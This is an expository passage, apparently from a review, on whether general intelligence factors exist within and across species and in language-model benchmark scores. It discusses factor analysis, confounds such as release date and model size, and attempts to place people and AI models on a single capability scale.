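Laboratory tasks can also distort comparisons between species. Rats learn to find a hidden platform in a pool of water more easily than mice do. *Rodent models in neuroscience research* explains that wild rats dig burrows near water and swim a lot, while mice avoid water when they can. In a similar test on dry land, the two species did equally well. A researcher who had used only the pool might have concluded that rats have better spatial memory.

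The psychologist Euan Macphail called such influences, which include an animal's senses, its motives and the way it moves, contextual variables. He proposed as a null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, and he challenged researchers to find a difference that contextual variables could not explain. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, largely support him. They find no differences in the kinds of thinking these animals can do, and argue that species differ mainly in how much researchers have to allow for context before an animal succeeds.

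Differences in motivation can look like differences in ability even within one species. In some studies of marmosets and their relatives, females solved more problems than males, but they were also keener on the food rewards, while the males spent more time looking out for danger. When researchers accounted for attention to the task, the males did as well as the females.

Burkart and colleagues think that reversal learning largely avoids this difficulty, because each animal must first learn the original choice to a set standard. An animal with poor eyesight would take longer to reach that standard, but would then start the reversal on more equal terms. Shuker and colleagues are not convinced, because primates differ in how well they judge depth and handle objects, and these skills correlate with the size of the brain areas that support them and with overall brain size. Good eyesight and dexterity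 could help a species in many experiments, so *G* could partly reflect those abilities.

Comparisons between humans and chimpanzees also depend on the tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises Herrmann's earlier comparison of the two. Young children and chimpanzees performed about equally well on tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of objects, but the children did much better on social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration. If all the tasks were combined into one score, the gap between the species would depend on how many social tasks the researchers included.

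### Two species and two tasks

A general factor within each of two species does not determine which species ranks higher. Suppose species A averages 10 on one task and 2 on another, while species B averages 2 and 10. Within each species, scores on each task have a standard deviation of 1, and the two tasks correlate at 0.6. The first component then accounts for 80 per cent of the variance within each species and gives the tasks equal weight.

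| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong member of species A | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Average member of species A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Strong member of species B | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Average member of species B | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The total is a sensible way to compare two members of species A, because an animal that does well on one task usually does well on the other. It is a poor way to compare animals from different species, because the strong member of species B has a higher total than the average member of species A but is far worse at task 1.

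The species averages have the same total only because the tasks have equal weight. If task 1 counts for slightly more than half, species A comes out ahead, and if it counts for slightly less, species B does. The correlation of 0.6 doesn't determine how to weigh an 8-point advantage on one task against an 8-point advantage on the other.

Pooling equal numbers of animals from both species gives a correlation of −0.91 between the tasks, because the difference between the species outweighs the positive correlation within each. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

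The opposite can also happen. Average scores on two tasks might rise together across 20 species, even though the scores are unrelated among individuals within each species. A study of species averages would then find a strong *G*, but a study of individuals within any one species would not find *g*.

Studies that test individuals from several species together have found little sign of a general factor. Herrmann and Call (2012) found none in 23 great apes of four species, although some individuals did consistently well. Federica Amici and colleagues (2012) analysed 17 tasks taken by 99 apes and monkeys of seven species. Species and type of task explained most of the variation, and the results did not support *g* or *G*. Burkart and colleagues suggest that these species may have been too similar for *G* to show, and that individual scores contain more noise than species averages. Both explanations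 are plausible, but the same results would be expected if species had different strengths, as in the example.

### A difference between individuals or something inside each one

The same problem applies to statements such as "people have more *g* than chimpanzees". In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, Borsboom and Dolan (2006) criticised the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa's proposal that *g* evolved as a mental mechanism for dealing with new problems, such as stopping a bush fire or crossing a flooded river. They argued that the evidence for *g* concerns why some people score higher than others on many tests, not how a person solves a problem.

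They compare *g* to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may cause differences in health, athletic ability and the chance of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a researcher could still infer birth weight from the correlations between these outcomes, using the same factor model that psychologists use for *g*. The inference could be correct, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that each person contains a birth-weight mechanism, because many processes in the body determine what a baby weighs.

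Borsboom and Dolan therefore distinguish a mechanism from a variable. A heart is a mechanism, and a doctor can find one by examining a single person. A variable such as *g* has a value for each person, but researchers can discover it only by comparing people. If everyone in a population had identical abilities, their test scores would not correlate and there would be no *g*, but they could all still reason and learn. This extends the argument of Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden that a cause of differences between people need not operate within each person.

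Kanazawa replied that a universal trait can also vary. All healthy humans walk on two legs, for example, but some run faster than others. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues rejected this defence in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated*. The comparison has a weakness, because we can see that a person walks on two legs without comparing running speeds, whereas the main evidence for *g* is a pattern of differences between individuals. Someone who thinks those differences reflect how well one universal mechanism works needs separate evidence that the mechanism exists.

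The point also applies to whole species. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* describes *g* as a feature of the population tested, not a measure of how general any individual's abilities are. It adds that ability scores estimated within one population are not properly comparable with those from another, even when both take the same tests, and that this problem also affects comparisons between people and AI systems.

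However, the argument does not rule out every comparison between species. Birth weight, like *g*, is a variable, yet we can compare the birth weights of elephants and mice because scales measure both in the same way. Borsboom and Dolan also accept that differences in how well a mechanism works could explain differences in *g*, just as differences between eyes explain differences in eyesight. To compare species on *g*, a researcher would need to find a cause of *g* that can be measured in the same way in each species.

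### Brain size at both levels

Brain size is an obvious candidate for a cause that could contribute to both *g* and *G*, since larger brains may help both individuals and species do better on many tasks. Across primate species, brain size correlated strongly with both Deaner's general factor and the one based on published observations. Among humans, people with larger brains tend to score somewhat higher on *g*.

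In an experiment with 20 rats, some had smaller brains because they had been exposed to a chemical before birth. Rats with heavier brains scored higher on a general factor. This comes closer to testing whether brain size affects scores than a correlation among healthy animals does, although the chemical may have harmed the brain in other ways.

Self-control might be another shared cause. In mice, the general factor correlates with selective attention and working memory. Burkart and colleagues compared Deaner's factor, *G*, with self-control scores from a separate primate study. Across 11 groups, self-control accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in *G*, even after allowing for how closely the groups were related.

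In another of the commentaries, Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues looked for a direct link and found that children outperformed chimpanzees by more on tasks with higher *g* loadings. The relation became stronger as they removed the tasks on which children differed least from one another, and it was almost perfect when only three tasks remained. Burkart and colleagues say this solves the puzzle of the studies that tested several species together. But three tasks are very few, and two unrelated sets of three random numbers have about a one in ten chance of correlating above 0.95.

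*G* and *g* may also have different causes. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch suggest that harmful mutations usually damage several abilities at once, so individuals with more of these mutations would do worse on most tasks. This would produce *g* in almost any species but could not explain *G*. Franck Ramus, like Thomson, thinks many overlapping causes are enough. Because each gene affects several brain functions, two species that drift apart genetically will differ in many abilities, and he expects this to produce *G* without any single general ability.

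Burkart and colleagues accept that *g* may emerge from many processes, but argue that natural selection could still act on it. They also concede that brain size explains only a modest part of human *g*. Brain size is less useful for comparing distantly related animals. Irene Pepperberg, who studies parrots, points out that parrots and crows can have as many forebrain neurons as primates with much larger brains.

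Even a cause that acted the same way within every species would not always rank the species. Species A and B could have brains of the same average size, and a slightly larger brain could add a point on both tasks in either species. Brain size would then help explain *g* within each species, but would not show whether strength on task 1 counts for more than strength on task 2.

The primate studies give some support for ranking species whose averages differ in the same direction on most tasks, such as great apes and lemurs. That support comes from comparing the species themselves, and it applies only to species that can be tested fairly on the same tasks. Burkart and colleagues agree that comparisons remain problematic for animals as different as octopuses, whose senses and bodies have little in common with those of primates.

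## The general factor in scores of AI language models

Species are hard to compare because a task may suit one animal's senses or body better than another's. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, avoid much of this difficulty because researchers can give thousands of them the same written questions. Researchers already score the models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. To look for a general factor, they treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

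Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

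### 591 models and twelve tests

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were slight variations on others, because anyone can train a published model a little further and upload it under a new name. Treating each variation as a separate test-taker would count nearly the same model many times.

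The researchers used a clustering program to remove models that were essentially redundant, and dropped others that had since disappeared from the site. This left 2,415. They then removed models whose names were very similar to another's if both had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training), which left 591. Names are a crude guide to how alike two models are, but the results were much the same with all 2,415 models, and with 1,599 that the researchers selected by judgement.

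The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All the correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people. The general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and a test of algebra and statistics had the highest loading on it, at 0.96.

Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors below the general one, but that model gave impossible results, and a single factor alone fitted poorly. Their final model had a general factor, one group factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. They chose this model after seeing the data, so its good fit is weak evidence for its details. The large general factor is more certain, because correlations averaging 0.73 would produce one regardless of those details.

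Measurement error explains part of the difference between the models' correlations and those of people. The tests of the models had a median reliability of 0.97, whereas Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of Wechsler subtests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. With a reliability of 0.8, Spearman's correction raises a human correlation of 0.5 to about 0.63, but it raises the models' 0.73 only to about 0.75. Correcting both removes a little under half of the gap.

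The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and none involved spatial tasks. Scores on the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost interchangeable. However, the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, even though they are also similar to one another.

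Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence. Gignac defines artificial intelligence in terms of novel tasks, but a model's training data may have included similar questions. Its scores would then measure achievement rather than intelligence, like those of a pupil who has studied the syllabus. A general factor doesn't show which of the two the scores measure, because school examination results have one too.

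### How many factors to keep

Other researchers have found between one and eight factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their team included Conway, who had helped to develop process overlap theory. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found five in scores on difficult reasoning tasks. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, found two in tasks adapted from psychology laboratories, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found one.

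| Researchers | Models | Tests | Factors or components kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Kearns | a large sample | 19 | 5 |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 2 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

Some of this disagreement comes from the rule for choosing which factors to keep. A table of 12 benchmarks always has 12 eigenvalues, and the smaller ones may reflect only chance. Under the Kaiser rule, researchers keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single test. Chance alone can produce many such factors in a small sample. If 60 models took 44 unrelated tests, about 17 eigenvalues would exceed 1. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule and a threshold for the total variance explained.

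Parallel analysis is stricter. The researcher generates random data with the same number of models and tests, and keeps only the factors with larger eigenvalues than the random data produce. Kearns, Hou and colleagues, and Zhu all used this method but found different numbers of factors, so the result also depends on the tests and models. With more models, weaker factors pass because chance produces smaller eigenvalues.

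A very strong first factor makes it harder for any other factor to pass. In Zhu's data the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, which left only 2.47 for the other eleven components. The second eigenvalue was 0.91. To pass, it needed to exceed 1.57, which is almost two-thirds of the remaining variance.

Zhu therefore also hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other 11, using either a single average or three factors. He was mainly interested in four "economic" benchmarks, which consist of tasks resembling paid professional work. The single average predicted 77 per cent of the variance in these scores, and the three factors predicted 81 per cent.

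The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, and the other eight benchmarks showed a similar one. It appeared only with the linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. One number therefore summarises these scores very well, but it leaves out some real differences between models that parallel analysis did not detect.

### A population of products

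Krakauer points out that early language models do badly at nearly everything and later ones do well, so a sample that covers several years will show high correlations between test scores. Each company designs its next model to improve on the last, whereas the human populations that psychologists sample change slowly.

Suppose scores on two benchmarks are unrelated within each of two generations of models, but the newer generation averages 3 standard deviations higher on both. Pooling equal numbers of models from each generation produces a correlation of 0.69. Age has the same effect in children, who get better at most tests as they grow, so Spearman adjusted his schoolboys' results for age. For models, the equivalent of age is release date. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with scores for models released between 2019 and 2025, and notes that models released so far apart will rank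 in the same order on almost any test.

Developers also know the main benchmarks in advance and try to do well on them. When most models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers turn to harder ones. Models and benchmarks therefore change in response to each other every few months.

These changes affect which factors a researcher can find. As Borsboom and Dolan noted of *g*, a factor appears only where test-takers differ, so an ability that every model has, or that none has, goes undetected. *ADeLe* (ADeLe Team, 2026) gives this as one reason why studies of different generations of models disagree. Another is that some sets of benchmarks cover too few abilities. A factor found among one year's models may be missing the next year even if the ability is as important as before.

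### Allowing for release date and size

Krakauer studied 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, but release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. If two benchmarks shared only a time trend that explained 60 per cent of the variance in each, they would still correlate at 0.6.

Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each model's scores. The average correlation between benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. A model that was better than others of its time on one benchmark was usually better on the rest.

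Zhu made the same adjustment with newer data, taken from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Each of his 96 rows was a configuration, so the same model could appear more than once with different settings for how much it reasons before answering. Release date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. After Zhu adjusted for it, the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the uncertainty is large enough that the data are compatible with no fall at all. When he kept only one row for each model, the fall was 24 percentage points.

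Adjusting for date can also remove too much. Newer models really are better, and if one underlying ability improved steadily over time, the adjustment would discard part of the evidence for it.

Model size is another possible explanation for the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. The correlation with size (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.70 for Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor and 0.80 for the first component in Hou and colleagues' data.

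Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size. When he adjusted for the number of parameters, the average correlation between his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, but much of the general factor remained. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62 to 49 per cent of the variance.

Kearns also proposed a statistical model that takes the size of the language models into account and allows scores to level off near the top of the scale. In this model, two factors explaining 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance replace one dominant factor explaining 72 per cent. But a version that allowed for the levelling off and ignored size gave almost the same result, with 41 and 37 per cent. The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared because of how Kearns transformed the scores, not because he took size into account.

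When Hou and colleagues adjusted for size, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 39 to 27 per cent. Size and date thus each account for only part of the positive manifold among models. The number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, since a large model trained on little text may do worse than a small one trained on a lot.

### Whether the factor is weakening

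Krakauer also argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has since begun to break up. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each. The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of the average share of the variance that the first component would have explained if the benchmarks had been unrelated.

| Period | Models | First component's share | Average share by chance |
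|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | about 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | about 45% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | about 50% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | about 60% |

The fall to 64 per cent coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor then appeared, separating difficult reasoning from recall. But he had only four models from this period and acknowledges that they can't confirm this. Four models would give a similar figure even if the benchmarks were unrelated to one another.

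A decline could also have a simpler explanation. By late 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on some older benchmarks. When the real differences between scores are very small, errors in the questions and other sources of noise matter more, and correlations fall. When Krakauer analysed all the models together, including the newest, the first component still accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance.

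As further evidence of specialisation, he reports that after he removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the 10 averaged −0.24. But an average close to this is almost unavoidable. If a component gives five tests equal weight, what remains of each model's scores must add up to zero, and the leftover correlations then average about −0.25.

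Among the residuals, competition mathematics correlated with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic correlated with programming. The same pairs had the highest correlations when Krakauer removed the time trend instead. These may be group factors among models, but the evidence comes from 19 models and five benchmarks. In Zhu's larger and later sample, the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance, so there is no sign there that the general factor has disappeared.

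### Deep and contingent explanations

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind Epoch AI's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component gave every listed benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half the variance. Burnham estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have strengthened this pattern.

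A second component was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks that involve operating a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the word "Claudiness" in the title.

Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. This is the common-cause claim applied to machines. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and a developer must work on each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and companies pay for the work.

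He concedes that the scores would look much the same in either world. He takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's focus on programming and computer use did not make its models outstanding at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries is stronger evidence. But they might spend this way even in the deep world if the material improved the underlying ability.

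Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a similar mixture in 34 models from ten companies. Scores on a programming benchmark and a science benchmark correlated at 0.72. Google's models tended to do better at science than expected from their programming scores, and Anthropic's tended to do worse. Amin relied mostly on the companies' own reported scores and did not adjust for release date, so the 0.72 partly reflects general progress. The differences between companies are more useful because they suggest that developers can improve one ability more than another.

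Burnham proposes testing models on an unusual task that no developer has prepared for. If performance on it still followed general capability, that would support the deep account. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for the models.

Some recent benchmarks come close to this test. Companies have little commercial reason to train models on the laboratory tasks that Hou and colleagues used, yet larger models did better on them overall. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three tests that psychologists use with patients, including one that requires people to notice when a sorting rule has changed. Scores on these tests correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks. Both results suggest that models also improve at tasks that developers do not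 target. But Hou and colleagues did not check whether the models' training data included their published materials.

The evidence from creativity tests is less clear. According to *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor accounts for 81.5 per cent of the variance in the creativity of 83 models across six domains. After the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, it still accounted for 76.8 per cent. The factor therefore reflects more than the reasoning ability measured by the fluid reasoning test. It could still reflect a more general ability, because one reasoning test measures such an ability imperfectly.

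### What could make the scores rise together

At least four causes could explain the general factor in model scores, similar to those psychologists have proposed for people. The first is the size of a model and the computing power used to train it, for which there is experimental evidence. Ilić and Gignac describe a study in which researchers trained versions of PaLM 2 with between 3.86 and 16.1 billion parameters. Performance on 27 benchmarks rose with size, though not linearly on all of them.

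Model size is therefore a common cause of benchmark scores, but it isn't an ability. Like better childhood nutrition, it may improve everything at once, so its effect can't show whether there is one ability or many. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hundreds of models and 12 benchmarks, reports that different skills benefit from different ways of using computing power, so adding more of it doesn't have a single effect.

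Shared training data would work more like Thomson's sampling model. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and benchmarks in different subjects draw on many of the same facts, phrases and methods. A model that had learned more of this material than others would tend to score higher on all the benchmarks. Identical data would not produce correlations, because every model would benefit equally. Leaked benchmark questions could also produce correlations if some developers' data contained more of them.

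Transfer between skills corresponds to mutualism. Learning to program, for instance, might help a model learn step-by-step reasoning in mathematics. Burnham recalls that early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. This is good evidence that one kind of training can have broad benefits, but weaker evidence for transfer, because web text contains examples of most of those tasks.

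The contingent account, in which developers work on every benchmark at once, places the common cause outside the model. A company with more money and better engineers can improve its model's programming, mathematics and medical knowledge separately, and all three scores will be higher than a poorer company's. The closest parallel in people is a school that teaches every subject well.

### An experiment to separate the causes

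Researchers can't separate these causes by comparing released models, because a rich company tends to have larger models, more data and more specialised training. A researcher could separate them by training a few hundred small models from scratch, independently randomising each model's size, its amount of general text, and its amounts of extra training in mathematics, programming and law. The researcher would write the test questions afterwards and keep them secret.

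| Main cause of the correlations | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A single ability | Any training that improves this ability raises all scores in proportion to their loadings |
| Size | Scores correlate across the whole set, but hardly at all among models of the same size |
| Overlapping data | Extra mathematics training raises scores only on tests that use the same material |
| Transfer between skills | Models that have learned mathematics then need fewer examples to learn programming |
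| Separate work by developers | Extra mathematics training raises only mathematics scores, and the correlations largely disappear |

The experiment could show that several of these effects occur together. It would leave some doubt about the largest models, which might transfer skills in ways that small ones don't.

Amin has already made a much smaller comparison, of one model, GPT-5.4, at two levels of computing power per question. Nothing else about the model changed, but at the higher level its science score rose by 7.8 percentage points relative to what its programming score would predict. If extra computing power had acted through a single ability, both scores should have risen along the usual trend. But models typically lie about 8 points from that trend, so a single case is only suggestive.

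### The same tasks in people and models

Even if the general factor in models has a single cause, *g* in people need not have the same one. Hou and colleagues compared how the same tasks correlate in people and in models. Two of the tasks, repeating a list of digits and deciding whether a letter matches the one two or three places earlier, test working memory. Scores on these two tasks correlated at 0.32 among 345 people but only 0.08 among the models. The models' scores were highly reliable, so measurement error doesn't explain the difference.

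In another group of people, scores on repeating digits were almost unrelated to scores on the Stroop task, in which the test-taker names a colour and ignores a conflicting word. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.44 among the models. Sorting the tasks into the usual psychological categories, such as working memory and episodic memory, predicted the models' scores no more reliably than sorting them at random.

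These are comparisons of individual pairs. When Hou and colleagues compared the overall grouping of five tasks in people and models, the difference was not statistically significant. Converting the tasks to text also changed them, because the earlier digits and letters remained in the models' input when they answered, whereas people had to remember them. A test with the same name and scoring can therefore place different demands on a person and a model.

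## Placing people and AI systems on one scale

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model a single number based on its benchmark scores. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added people to the scale. This is one of the most direct attempts so far to act on the cross-kind claim, and its difficulties show what the claim requires.

### How the index joins benchmarks

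Models rarely all take the same tests, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. To get round this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that relates a model's capability, C, to a benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope, α, sets how sharply the score changes as capability moves above or below that point. With a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model half a unit below it should score 27 per cent.

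A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Suppose an old model and a middle one took benchmark 1, while the middle model and a new one took benchmark 2. The program can use the middle model's two scores to estimate how much harder benchmark 2 is, and so compare the old and new models even though they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

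The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula assumes that each model has only one capability. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. Burnham's "Claudiness" (good at programming, poor with images) also appears in their data, and Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern.

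### Human groups on the index

The first version of General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treated groups of people as extra models. The Lab collected human scores from published studies, sorted them by expertise and ran the same program on them.

| Group | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Educated people outside their own field | 1.54 |
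| Experts in the field | 2.54 |
| GPT-5, the strongest model in the data | 2.81 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

The Lab got this sensible-looking order only after removing eight benchmarks that people find easy, including tests of common sense, simple physics and visual puzzles. When it kept them in, average people ranked above experts.

Missing data explains much of this. Average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, which the program rated as hard because models had struggled with them, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. When the Lab filled in perfect scores for the more educated groups on tests where average people scored over 90 per cent, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked higher than they should have.

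The human scores are also based on very little data. The figure for top performers comes from two results, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from the best player on a geography benchmark. The "experts" differ by subject, with chemists answering the chemistry questions and mathematicians the mathematics questions, so no individual has the profile that the scale assigns to an expert.

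### Why reversals matter

Leaving out the eight benchmarks removed the results that don't fit a single scale. The index's formula gives a test-taker with higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark. A test-taker expected to beat another on one benchmark must therefore have the higher capability, and should beat it on all the others too. The same holds for any model in which expected scores rise with one ability, whatever the shape of the curves. Chance can reverse the order on a particular day, but a reversal that persists over many questions rules out a single ability.

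Hou and colleagues found a clear case in their 54 language models. The models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people. They correctly repeated three digits backwards only 61 per cent of the time, while people did so 96 per cent of the time.

The models did better on the task that people found much harder, probably because the digits were still in their input. They could repeat the digits by copying them, while reversing them required an extra step that many models did badly. A mixture of strong and weak models is a less likely explanation. Even if only one ability is involved, a mixed group can have a higher average than a more uniform group on a hard test and a lower average on an easy one, but that doesn't easily explain why the models did better on the harder task.

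Reversals also occur between people. If scores on two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, then in a third of all pairs of people, the one who does better on the first test does worse on the second. For digit span and the Stroop task, which correlated at only 0.06 in people, the figure is nearly half. Measurement error causes some of these reversals, but group factors cause many others. A strict single-ability model is therefore false for people too, though psychologists still find an overall score useful.

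How well one scale compares two test-takers depends on how much of the difference between them lies along the shared direction, meaning the part of the gap that is the same on every test. Suppose six tests all correlate at 0.5 among people, and a model's gaps from the average person are measured in human standard deviations. The total difference is the sum of the squared gaps, and the part along the shared direction is six times the square of the average gap.

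| Comparison | Gap on each of four knowledge tests | Gap on each of two puzzle tests | Share along the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people picked at random | varies | varies | 58%, on average |
| Model A and the average person | +3 | −2 | 24% |
| Model B and the average person | +3 | +2 | 97% |

An overall score describes the difference between two people moderately well, but it leaves out most of the difference between model A and a person. Model B is ahead on every test, so it ranks higher however the tests are weighted, though someone could still add a test on which it does badly. In the two-species example, the gaps were 8 and −8, so none of the difference was along the shared direction.

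### Four abilities in place of one

The Lab's second version, from the end of August 2026, brought back the easy benchmarks and scored every model and human group on four abilities. A benchmark can draw on all four to different degrees, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The Lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). Four abilities predicted scores left out of the analysis better than a single ability did, by a margin about 30 times its standard error.

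Whether people or models ranked higher depended on the ability. The best models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, where broad recall raises benchmark scores. On fluid intelligence, every human group except average people ranked above the best models in the data. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so this result doesn't show that people still lead. People also appeared to lead on the older question-answering tests, but nobody had given those tests to recent models.

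The data filled only 6 per cent of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, with about six scores for each test-taker. These are too few scores to determine four abilities, because many combinations of abilities could explain them. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of abilities.

The Lab therefore added two assumptions. It required that experts be at least as good as educated non-experts on every ability, and that committees be at least as good as their members. It also favored results in which each new release of a model was better than the previous one. All ten runs then agreed on what the four abilities were, but four still placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic capabilities. The best models had probably passed average people on fluid intelligence in six runs but not in the other four.

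The first assumption rules out reversals between experts and non-experts, so the consistent order of human groups is not a finding. The better predictions are good evidence that more than one ability is needed, but weak evidence that there are four or that these are the right ones.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in both groups

Even in a complete table of scores, the same score can mean different things in different groups. Comparing groups requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. Under the standard definition, given in *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), test-takers with the same level of the ability must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

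In the usual factor model, this is a condition on the parts of one equation:

score = starting level + loading × ability + remainder

The starting level is the score expected from someone of average ability. If the loading differs between groups, the same gap in ability produces a different gap in scores. If the starting level differs, people of equal ability get different scores. The remainder must also vary equally in both groups.

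A difference in starting levels is easy to miss. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.7 in two generations, but more practice with that type of question has raised the younger generation's scores by 0.5 standard deviations. A younger person of average ability scores 0.5, and a psychologist who assumes invariance infers an ability of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71 standard deviations above average, an error of nearly 11 IQ points. Analysing each generation separately would not reveal the error, because adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves the correlations unchanged.

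Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, often by about 3 points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) compared generations in five data sets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia and found that measurement invariance did not hold. Scores on some subtests had changed by amounts that changes in the underlying abilities could not explain, so a given IQ score did not mean quite the same thing in both generations.

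The generations had the same kind of brain, spoke the same languages and took the same tests. A language model differs from a person in far more ways, and its training data may include thousands of worked examples of the questions on the test.

### Comparing the answers of people and models

One way to test for invariance is to check whether the same questions are hard for people and models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared human-based measures of difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps a question needs, with how hard the questions were for language models. In most datasets, the two had little or no positive correlation. However, a person's view of what makes a question hard can also be a poor guide to how other people do on it.

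Studies that use people's actual answers find more agreement. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), language models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. On a national achievement test in Brazil with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. Smaller models sometimes match the human pattern more closely than better ones do.

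If the order of difficulty differs between people and AI systems, the choice of questions can determine which group scores higher, much as the choice of tasks affects the gap between children and chimpanzees.

Researchers can also fit one statistical model to people and machines together. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Gor and colleagues that did this with 155 people and about 70 AI systems. The model estimated several skills for each test-taker, so the study could compare people and machines without placing them all in a single ranking.

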